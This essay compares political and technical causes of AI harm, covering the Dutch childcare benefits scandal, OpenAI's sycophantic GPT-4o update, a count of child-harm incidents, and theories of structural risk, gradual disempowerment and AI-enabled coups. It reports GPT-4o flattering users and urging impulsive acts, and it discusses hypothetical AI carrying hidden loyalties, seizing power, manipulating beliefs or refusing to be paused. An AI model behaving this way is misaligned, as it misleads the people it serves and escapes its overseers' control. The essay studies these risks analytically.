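Since 2005 the Netherlands has paid part of families' childcare costs through a benefit that the tax office administers. Parents on low incomes can receive up to 96 per cent of these costs. The office pays in advance and works out later what each family was entitled to, so parents whose claims turn out to be wrong owe money that they have usually already spent on childcare. A committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, questioned ministers and senior officials under oath. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), reconstructs how this arrangement ruined families.

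The trouble started with the law. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest court for benefit disputes, recommended a hardship clause that would let the office depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused because the office would handle so many payments that it needed to work like a machine, and Parliament passed the law without the clause. Politicians were also in a hurry to start the new benefits, and the office had inadequate computer systems until 2011. It could check claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later, which made fraud easier and left honest parents with unexpected debts.

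The harshest rule, which cancelled the entire benefit of parents who had not paid their own share of the childcare bill, was not written in the law. In 2009 the office asked the state's lawyer whether it could apply such a rule. The lawyer advised officials to judge each case individually and thought a proportionate reduction was possible, but said the strict reading could be argued. The office chose the strict reading, and the Council of State upheld it. Officials then extended it to paperwork, so a family could have to repay a whole year's benefit because of a missing signature. The poorest families owed the most because they had received the most. All this was in place before the risk-scoring model existed.

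In spring 2013 the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had collected rent and health benefits using false addresses. Weekers, the junior finance minister, promised more checks before payment and warned parliament that honest citizens might have to wait longer for their money. The finance ministry gave the benefits office €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it earn the money back every year by making fewer wrong payments. Managers used that figure to guide their decisions until 2019.

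The office introduced the model in the same year. As Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains, the model was trained on past claims that the office had classed as correct or incorrect. It scored each new claim by adding up weighted points for several dozen risk factors. The office approved low-scoring claims automatically. It suspended payment on those with the highest scores and passed them to an official. Applicants who were not Dutch citizens got higher scores, because citizenship was one of the risk factors. Officials did not know why a claim had scored highly, so they could not discount the part of the score that came from nationality.

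Officials also chose people to investigate without the model's help. A special team looked for childcare providers that organised fraud, and the office stopped payments to all of a suspected provider's clients before examining their individual claims. It did so even in the CAF 11 case, in which investigators concluded that the provider had not committed fraud. Senior officials assumed that 80 per cent of a suspected provider's clients were in the wrong, but the Tweede Kamer's committee found no figures to support this. Officials also selected some people manually by nationality. According to Amnesty International, an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led officials to investigate all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

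If the office labelled a debt as the result of intent or gross negligence, the parent could not have a repayment plan suited to their income. They had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, and the office could seize their car or force the sale of their home. Between 2012 and 2019 it applied this label to 25,000 to 35,000 people. The government later examined a sample of cases and judged the label unjustified in 94 per cent of them. A 2016 memo proposed applying it, without any check, to everyone who owed more than €3,000, so that the office could quickly clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans. The committee could not establish what happened to the proposal, though Amnesty International writes that the office did apply such a threshold.

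By June 2021, according to Amnesty International, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and about 70,000 children had received compensation. Families had lost jobs and homes, and some had broken up.

### What has happened since

The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Its response to the committee, Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), came with a decision to pay a flat-rate sum of at least €30,000 to each parent the office had wrongly accused. Amnesty International reported that 19,000 parents had received compensation by that June and that others would have to wait years, because the procedure was complicated and politicians kept changing their demands.

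The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that in May 2018 the tax office still held records of the second nationality of more than 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted in 2014, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said that unlawful processing "with an algorithm" had violated the right to non-discrimination, as IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports.

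A larger fine of €3.7 million followed for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Wolfsen said that the tax office had violated the rights of the 270,000 people on it and had often labelled them wrongly, with dire consequences (AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022)). EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022) lists inaccurate data and poor security among the breaches. The blacklist was separate from the risk model, and a list can do this kind of damage without machine learning.

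A second parliamentary inquiry into how the scandal could have happened concluded in February 2024 that the cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the courts had all failed, and that the use of data to fight fraud had violated rights to privacy and equal treatment. The committee warned in the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision presents its findings* that the patterns behind the scandal persisted and could produce others. In March 2025 another commission published *Erfenis van onrecht*, on the lasting effects on children from affected families whom the authorities had placed in care. On 8 May 2026 NL Times reported, under *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*, that a commission wanted a halt to data-driven profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

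### A fairer model and a kinder policy

An engineer would see many faults to fix in the Dutch model. The office could have removed the citizenship factor, measured how often the model wrongly flagged different groups, and shown officials the reasons for each score. Several of Amnesty International's demands would require such repairs by law. It wants to ban the use of nationality, ethnicity and stand-ins for them in risk scoring, end the use of opaque systems in fraud detection, and require human rights assessments before and during use.

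These measures would have spared some parents an investigation but done little for a Dutch citizen who forgot a signature. A perfectly fair model could have sent that claim to the same official, who would have applied the same rule. Greater accuracy might have made things worse, because the model was trained on the office's judgements of which claims were incorrect, and a more accurate model would have been better at finding parents for the office to punish.

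The political remedies would have helped more people. If the office had reduced benefits in proportion to the error, as it has done since December 2019, a high score would have caused an honest family a delay and some paperwork. Parents would also have been better off if someone other than the original decision-maker had heard their objections, and if the office had not had €25 million to earn back. The political explanation is therefore stronger here. Amnesty International, which focused on the model, accepts that the model was a small part of the scandal.

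Still, the political explanation does not fully account for who came under suspicion. Even if repayment had been proportionate, the model would have picked out foreigners more often. The data protection authority found that the citizenship factor had made the processing discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018. Including that factor was a design choice, but officials could not see its effect in the scores they used, so finding it took someone who understood the model.

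No one clearly wanted the outcome, either. In an earlier case, Weekers at first wanted parents to pay only the share they had missed, but he gave way when a court ruling seemed to leave no other option. His successor, Wiebes, also favoured a softer rule and was willing to raise it with another minister, but forgot to. According to the Tweede Kamer's committee, responsibility was spread so widely that for years nobody took charge of the whole problem. That is a political failure, but it differs from a case in which a system harms people because the harm serves its owner. The savings target comes closest to such a motive.

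The limits of the parliamentary inquiry also skew the evidence towards the political explanation. Parliament told the committee to find out what ministers and senior officials knew, and left the blacklists and nationality profiles out of its remit. The figure of 42,000 covers everyone who came forward, however the office had selected them, so it does not show how much of the harm involved the model.

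### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

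OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. Simon Willison, a software developer, found that account "relatively thin". His note on the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025), compared it to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality.

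The second explanation, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

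For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used people's feedback, its memory of them and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. Training on the main signal alone would favour the candid answer. If users' ratings count for 40 per cent of the total, the candid answer scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64 and the flattering one 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72, so training would push the model towards flattery. With these figures, the flattering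 answer scores higher once users' ratings count for more than about 29 per cent. OpenAI's posts do not give the real weights.

This is a technical failure in the strict sense. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but training produced it anyway. A charity that trained a chatbot on the same feedback could have made the same mistake.

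The update still had to get past a review. OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, though, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version.

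Only the expert testers, who try each model by hand before release, noticed anything wrong. Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but several were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though test results were good and users liked it. It released the update, and later said this was "the wrong call".

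### Who could have stopped it

The technical remedies are better tests for sycophancy and a better balance of reward signals, and OpenAI promised to work on both. But it also treated its mistake as partly organisational. Only two of the six commitments in its second explanation are about improving tests and measurements. Under the other four, the company would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch, sometimes invite volunteers to try a version early, give more weight to hands-on testing, and tell the public more about its updates. It said it would now block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials looked good.

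A critic who focuses on power would ask for more. OpenAI chose to treat users' approval as a sign of quality, both in training the model and in deciding to release it, and a company whose business depends on people returning to its product has an obvious reason to do so. Nobody outside the company could veto the launch, and OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The critic might propose an outside auditor with power to delay a release, or testers whose objections managers could not overrule. The OpenAI posts contain no evidence that commercial pressure drove the decision, but they are the company's own account, and OpenAI had little reason to look for such evidence.

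Commercial motive does not explain the reversal very well. If OpenAI had wanted only to please users, the early results gave it a reason to keep the new version. Yet it withdrew the update within days, perhaps because complaints threatened its reputation. An outside auditor might also have missed the fault, since an auditor using OpenAI's existing tests would have seen the same good results. Catching it required someone to know that sycophancy needed measuring and how to measure it.

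The technical explanation cannot account for the launch, since managers decided how much weight to give the testers' unease. Even so, the case favours the technical reading, because the fault arose in training without anyone choosing it, and going back to the earlier model removed it. The Dutch government could have switched off its risk model just as quickly, but that would have left a law without a hardship clause, courts that upheld the strict rule, and thousands of parents in debt.

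The two cases also had different investigators. Members of parliament investigated the Dutch government and found failures of government, while engineers at OpenAI investigated a model and found mostly failures of training and testing. Neither group was wrong, but a parliamentary inquiry into OpenAI or an engineering review of the Dutch model might have found more of the other kind of failure.

### A count of 1,331 incidents

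Two cases cannot show which pattern is more common. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI had harmed someone under 18, or plausibly could have. Most came from an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, and the rest from two smaller databases. The researchers coded each incident for the harm to individuals, the harm to the wider population and one "primary failure mode", the mechanism most directly involved in the harm.

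| Type of primary failure | Incidents | Share | Main kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment and organisation | 779 | 59% | Violating the norms of the setting (398), breaking rules or governance requirements (227), over-reliance or misleadingly human design (146) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | Unreliable performance (128), fabrication (47) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

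On this count, about one incident in seven was a failure of the model itself. Three cases show how the coding works. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into fake nudes, which the researchers coded as malicious use. A 14-year-old who had formed a long attachment to a Character.AI chatbot died by suicide, and the researchers coded the case as over-reliance or misleadingly human design. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The researchers coded this as a model failure, but they attribute its severity to the procedure around the model, which sent armed police without first having a person check.

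The boundaries between categories are debatable, and they affect the result. Snap's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and Jiao and colleagues coded this as a violation of the norms of its setting. An engineer could reasonably call it a model's failure to adjust to its user. A flattering chatbot like the April 2025 version of GPT-4o might be coded as over-reliance, and so count as a deployment failure even though the flattery came from training. Moving all 146 over-reliance incidents to model behaviour would raise the model's share from 15 to 26 per cent and lower deployment's to 48 per cent, though deployment would still be the largest group.

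On a test sample of 150 incidents, the coders' agreement on failure modes scored 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.80 for firm conclusions, so the team treats these findings as provisional. Disagreement may affect the four broad groups less than the individual categories, because the categories that coders had most trouble telling apart belong to the same group. These were violations of norms and breaches of governance in one pair, and improper use and malicious use in the other.

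A greater difficulty is that a failure recorded alongside a harm did not necessarily cause it. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge this and do not estimate what would have happened without the failure. Recording only one failure per incident also hides the others. The Dutch scandal would get one code, perhaps governance, and the citizenship factor would not be counted. The worked cases support the researchers' conclusion that harm to children is "overwhelmingly sociotechnical" in one respect, since several failures combined in each. But the percentages cannot show that deployment *causes* more harm than models do.

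The sample is biased because it relies mostly on English-language reports of events that were shocking or ended up in court. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely make the news, and faults that engineers catch before release never become incidents. A record of past harm to children also provides little evidence about the rare catastrophes that worry safety researchers. For the present harms it covers, the count does favour the social explanation if that includes misuse, such as making fake nudes with an app that was built for that purpose and works.

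### Which failures the public notices

Most people meet AI through its answers, which may affect the kind of explanation they find natural. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, April 2026) reports a survey of 960 people in the United States. Its 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso covered 12 kinds of failure that had occurred in real incidents, and eight experts checked which failure each scenario illustrated. In one, Waso states that no African country's name begins with K. In another, it recommends a recipe containing nuts to someone cooking for a friend with an allergy.

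Participants readily recognised failures visible in an answer, such as made-up facts. They often missed failures that began earlier, in decisions about design and release or in how developers had collected and used data. Yet many called on government, industry, users and the public to address the risks, rather than leaving them to engineers alone. A person can therefore notice only the visible technical failure and still want a political response.

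The survey may understate how much people miss. Li and colleagues left out the resources that AI consumes, because a single conversation seldom reveals them. The participants also read about failures, and it is easier to recognize a failure in a description than in an answer they want to believe.

Visibility may help explain why the Dutch case lasted so much longer. Users could see the flattery on their screens, and OpenAI was reversing it within four days. Dutch parents saw only a letter demanding money. When they asked what they had done wrong, the tax office often did not answer, and they could not know that a model had scored their claim or that their nationality had counted against them.

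## Theories that treat loss of human control as a political process

Investigators of the Dutch scandal and the ChatGPT update could identify decisions that went wrong. Some theorists worry more that humans could lose control through many decisions, each sensible for whoever makes it. They take catastrophe as seriously as AI safety researchers do, but look for its causes in markets, governments and armies as well as in AI systems.

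### Structural risk

By 2019 analysts usually sorted the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added structural risk, in which the situation pushes people towards harm. A more careful engineer might prevent an accident and a better-behaved user would prevent misuse, but replacing one person does little about a structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

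Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one account this helped turn a series of mostly defensive decisions into a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped a country find its rival's hidden missiles and submarines, the rival might feel pressure to escalate in a crisis before it lost them. AI could then make nuclear war more likely without being used in the fighting.

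Institutions also influence machines, as in the fatal Uber crash of 2018, which Kroll and colleagues also discuss. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. A structural explanation like this is more convincing if rival companies under the same pressure take the same risks than if one company is unusually reckless.

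Zwetsloot and Dafoe want historians and social scientists to join the engineers who work on AI risk, and they want governments to change the incentives through regulation, liability and international agreements. They admit that international agreements are harder, since no world authority can impose rules, but they cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as agreements that rivals still reached.

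Nearly every accident has incentives somewhere behind it, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that develops the idea, concedes that a class of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Calling a risk "structural" may also excuse people. In a comment on *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah wrote that the word suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Social critics have reason to be wary of the term, since a company can always say that the race left it no choice. But pressure does not remove responsibility. Uber's engineers still chose to turn off the brake, and their managers had helped to create the pressure.

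### Whose goals a system serves

If institutions push people to ask for harmful things, a system that does exactly what they ask adds to the danger. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, therefore distinguish *direct alignment*, in which a system's goals are consistent with those of its operator regardless of its effects on others, from *social alignment*, in which its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. The two differ when a system imposes externalities, which are effects on people who have not agreed to them and are not compensated.

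Suppose a company owns most of the rented flats in a town and tells its AI system to raise its income by every lawful means. The system asks before it does anything doubtful, reports honestly and stops when told to. It works out which tenants cannot easily move, perhaps because their children are settled at a local school, and raises their rents the most. It keeps some flats empty because scarcity pushes up the rent on the others, and it files a well-argued objection to every plan for new housing. Tenants pay $3 million more a year, and some families have to leave town. The company loses $1 million a year on the empty flats, so it gains $2 million overall.

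This system's direct alignment is perfect. The company controls its off switch, and making the system more obedient would only make it better at raising rents. The tenants need a rent law, a competition authority or a planning committee that can see through the objections.

Social alignment is harder to define. As Korinek and Balwit explain, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that no method short of dictatorship can reliably combine individuals' preferences into a complete and consistent ranking for society. Korinek and Balwit settle for a partial ranking, covering the choices people broadly agree on, such as saving lives, and leave the rest to politics. They propose impact assessments like those for new roads and airports, taxes on harmful uses and bans on the worst ones. They also want rules that apply directly to AI systems as well as to their operators. A regulator can check a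 lending algorithm for bias more easily than it can check the separate decisions of many loan officers.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated this problem on a grid where an assistant learned to help one user while a bystander moved around the same space. They measured the bystander's *empowerment*, or how much its actions determined what happened next. If a bystander has four moves that lead to four different squares, and makes each equally often, its empowerment over one step is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the assistant has moved boxes so that every move leaves the bystander in the same place, the bystander's empowerment is zero.

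Yang and colleagues compared the trained assistant with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of environments, depending on the conditions. They also proved that the bystander loses overall if ηδ > ε, where δ is the smallest loss that a harmful trade-off causes the bystander, η is the extra weight of such trade-offs in the trained assistant's behaviour, and ε is the most that the bystander can gain in other ways. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, and the experiments are more informative. With the layout held fixed, the amount of harm varied greatly with the assistant's objective, and a more capable assistant did not always do more harm. Engineers can therefore reduce harm to third parties if someone gives them a reason to. Unlike people, the simulated bystanders could not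 complain, vote or organise.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider a society in which AI has taken over most of the work. They don't assume that machines rebel or suddenly become more capable. They start from the premise that economies, states and cultures are "fairly aligned" with people, meaning these institutions broadly produce what people want. People keep them aligned explicitly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the institutions cannot function without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

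Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and labour's share is estimated to have been around 60 per cent for over a century. Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because they can do useful work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved into more complex ones. AI might do nearly all mental work, in which case wages would shrink and the owners of AI, or even AI systems themselves, would decide what the economy produced. A firm that insisted on human supervision would lose business to one that did not. Employers and students would also stop investing in skills that machines seemed about to acquire, which would increase reliance on the machines.

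States depend on citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and apply the law. Soldiers can refuse an order, and even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security service. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines for policing would depend less on the public and could stop protests before they grew. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can ignore its citizens. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's argument about an "intelligence curse", which makes a similar comparison.

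Culture has depended on people too. An idea that badly harmed the communities that held it tended to disappear as those communities were outcompeted by others. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly consume cultural works, harmful ideas could keep spreading without healthy human followers. People may welcome much of AI's role in culture, since an AI companion can offer more patience and affection than most people get from one another.

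These institutions may fail to correct each other, because the remedy for one can weaken another. If automation destroys wages, a government can tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on a state that no longer relied on taxing their wages. Companies that profit from automation could also spend the proceeds on lobbying and advertising to protect automation.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people lose influence, though they may grow richer. In *absolute disempowerment*, people cannot meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials, which could end in human extinction. This could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions, as the landlord's system did.

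To detect a loss of human control, proponents of the theory would measure AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the share of popular culture that people create, and how much democratic procedures affect policy. A fall in wages would not confirm the theory unless researchers also found that governments and companies became less attentive to people as they needed them less.

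Kulveit and colleagues propose compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI systems may own, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect restrictions on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because a country that adopts them may fall behind one that does not. They also say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) adds that governments should tax AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The paper overstates the parallel with oil when it says that most people in states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment, since their citizens are fairly prosperous but have little say in government.

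### Accumulative existential risk

Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that keep running but stop serving people, whereas Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes institutions that break. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, an existential catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

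Kasirzadeh illustrates this with "the perfect storm MISTER", a scenario of a catastrophe that no single AI system in it could have caused. The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By 2040, fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, hackers can get into important networks through household devices, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments cannot coordinate a response because so few people believe what they hear, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

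The accumulative hypothesis bears on the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety. Kasirzadeh cites an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said that his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If the hypothesis is right, some of the harms that Gebru studies could help cause the catastrophe that Hinton fears. The hypothesis does not imply that all of them would, and Kasirzadeh limits the scenario to harms that could affect whole systems.

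One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives Covid-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it is weak evidence for an irreversible collapse. A series of AI-related shocks that spread further and took longer to repair each time would be stronger evidence.

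Kasirzadeh recommends central, international control of the most advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of regulators who watch particular sectors and share what they find. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) follows up part of this work by mapping the steps through which automation could leave people unable to afford to live. Its recommendations are also mostly for action outside the laboratory, to manage how society adopts AI and make sure that people's needs are met.

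### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson and colleagues (2025) argue that a small group could also deliberately use AI to seize control of a state. Plotters have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI could replace these people. Leaders might staff an army or a ministry with AI systems loyal to them personally. A developer might build secret loyalties into systems that others later use, or a few people might keep the most powerful capabilities for themselves. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against AI assistance with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems.

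The theory would gain strong support if an audit found a hidden loyalty, or if a government automated the jobs in which people could refuse an illegal order. *PowerBench* (2026) tests a smaller part of the theory. It measures how much language models help users who want to shift power, and whether that help depends on the user's nationality or language, or on whether the user is a person or an AI agent. It does not measure how likely a coup is. It notes that Anthropic's policies forbid help with the illegitimate concentration of power. But a company's leaders can change its rules, so the rules restrain them less reliably than they restrain customers.

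Existing AI systems show some of the conditions that would help an aspiring autocrat. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, traced six systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. They found that officials used administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment, and that users ignored procedures meant to provide human oversight. Centralised systems under security and military agencies often escaped formal scrutiny. In fragmented systems, so many organisations shared responsibility that it was hard to hold any of them to account. Spreading control among more institutions may therefore be a poor safeguard unless each has a clear duty to object.

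AI might also make autocrats less secure. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that machines can only simulate the loyalty on which strong states rely, and that automation would leave such states with more redundant and discontented citizens. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* adds that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power and could not easily use people to keep it in check, which would make it easier for misaligned systems to take power. Direct alignment is therefore the clearest case of a purely technical advance that could make the political danger worse, since doing it well would help a coup succeed.

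### Whether anyone could test these theories

Permanence is the most alarming part of each theory and the hardest to observe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of both effective human influence and any realistic means of restoring it, and points out that dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to either loss. Researchers could measure a decline in influence as it happened, but might not know it was irreversible until people had tried and failed to reverse it.

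The measurements are not yet well defined. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that even for military AI alone, gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it. Without one, supporters of the theory could count almost any outcome as evidence for it. Relative disempowerment is compatible with prosperity, so rising incomes would not refute it, and falling incomes would seem to confirm absolute disempowerment. A fairer test would be to state in advance how much less responsive to voters a government should become as its revenue from their work falls.

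Smaller studies can examine individual steps. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use AI assistants and suggests how these might add up. Workers will probably face competition from people working with AI before they face autonomous machines. If people working with AI produce more, but their work expresses values they would not otherwise endorse, important work could drift away from human values even while people still do some of it. Evidence of disempowerment in people's use of AI would support that step, but it would not show that whole economies or governments follow.

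### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička objects that Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh both describe a society that slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. They discuss feedback loops that make matters worse but say little about those that might help. Yet people have often organised against disruptive technology, including the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who struck in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. A uniform worldwide decline also seems unlikely because institutions differ. Jedlička expects the European Union's protections for workers to absorb some of the shock, and the Chinese Communist Party to control the spread of AI more tightly. The expectation of powerful AI could itself provoke serious conflict, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before the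 technology arrives.

This is a serious gap in the two theories, although Jedlička overstates it a little. Kasirzadeh's model allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt, which they expect automated surveillance and policing to suppress. The historical examples are also less reassuring than they look. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios needed scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that AI will remove this kind of power. Resistance is therefore most likely to work while employers and governments still need people, which makes early action more valuable under either theory.

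Others expect ordinary politics to cope with disempowerment. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, considers the objection that its plan would speed up disempowerment. It answers that governments could direct redistribution towards people who lose their jobs, and that protection against other kinds of disempowerment will come from politics. This answer is reasonable as long as elections still change what governments do, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they always will.

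### Why controllable systems are still necessary

Technical work on alignment is still necessary under all of these theories. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and Korinek and Balwit say that society needs both direct and social alignment. If a court ordered the landlord to stop withholding flats, the order would achieve little unless the landlord could make the system obey. The same is true of any tax, audit or human veto that depends on an AI system reporting its actions honestly.

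Designing an AI system to protect everyone's power does not avoid the problem either. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a system that aims to increase people's power and distribute it fairly. As side effects, the system might manipulate people's beliefs, shift power from some people to others, and sometimes refuse to let anyone pause it. If a legislature voted to pause such a system, it would still need engineers who knew how to make the system comply.

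## Whether the two concerns compete, and how far apart the researchers are

Theorists of gradual disempowerment treat present and future harms as parts of one process. Many other critics of AI think that concerns about the two compete. According to the *distraction argument*, focusing on existential risk draws attention and money away from harms that people already suffer. This is a causal claim, so evidence can count for or against it. The argument has several versions, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

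### Limited attention, limited money and free advertising

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other computer scientists wrote soon after the extinction statement of May 2023, contains the fullest statement of the first two versions. They point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. Attention is limited too, and because people take cues from one another about what deserves it, public discussion tends to settle on a few subjects. They conclude that making extinction a global priority would take attention and resources away from work on privacy, cybersecurity, biased decisions and AI's effect on workers.

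Richards and colleagues compare a rogue superintelligence to an asteroid. An asteroid could end human civilisation, yet governments spend little on deflecting one because a strike is unlikely and other problems, such as the move to clean energy, are more pressing. They also warn against a form of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so anyone who reasons this way will rank extinction above every other problem, however unlikely it is. They do not want research on extinction risk to stop, and they think some of it, such as work on detecting manipulative AI, is useful now. They object only to ranking extinction by AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

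The argument that existential risk is a distraction depends heavily on how likely people already think that risk is. If astronomers gave an asteroid a one in ten chance of hitting the Earth this decade, few people would call the money spent on deflecting it a distraction. Critics who use the word are assuming that existential risk matters less than the problems it displaces, which is what the two sides disagree about.

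Richards and colleagues point out that a law against publishing powerful models might help to prevent an uncontrollable AI, but could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Legislators would have to choose between reducing the first risk and avoiding the other two harms, even if they had unlimited time.

In the third version, talk of extinction works as advertising. Companies often say they are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. In a chapter of *Artificial Power* on what it calls the mythology around AGI, the AI Now Institute argues that the promise of AGI has become a reason to put AI companies ahead of everything else. For example, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, dismissed worries about data centres' effect on the climate by saying that people are not organised to solve climate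 change and AGI has the best chance of doing so. In the institute's view, warnings about extinction have much the same effect as this promise, because they make flawed systems seem all-powerful, which attracts investors and customers and encourages governments to race against China.

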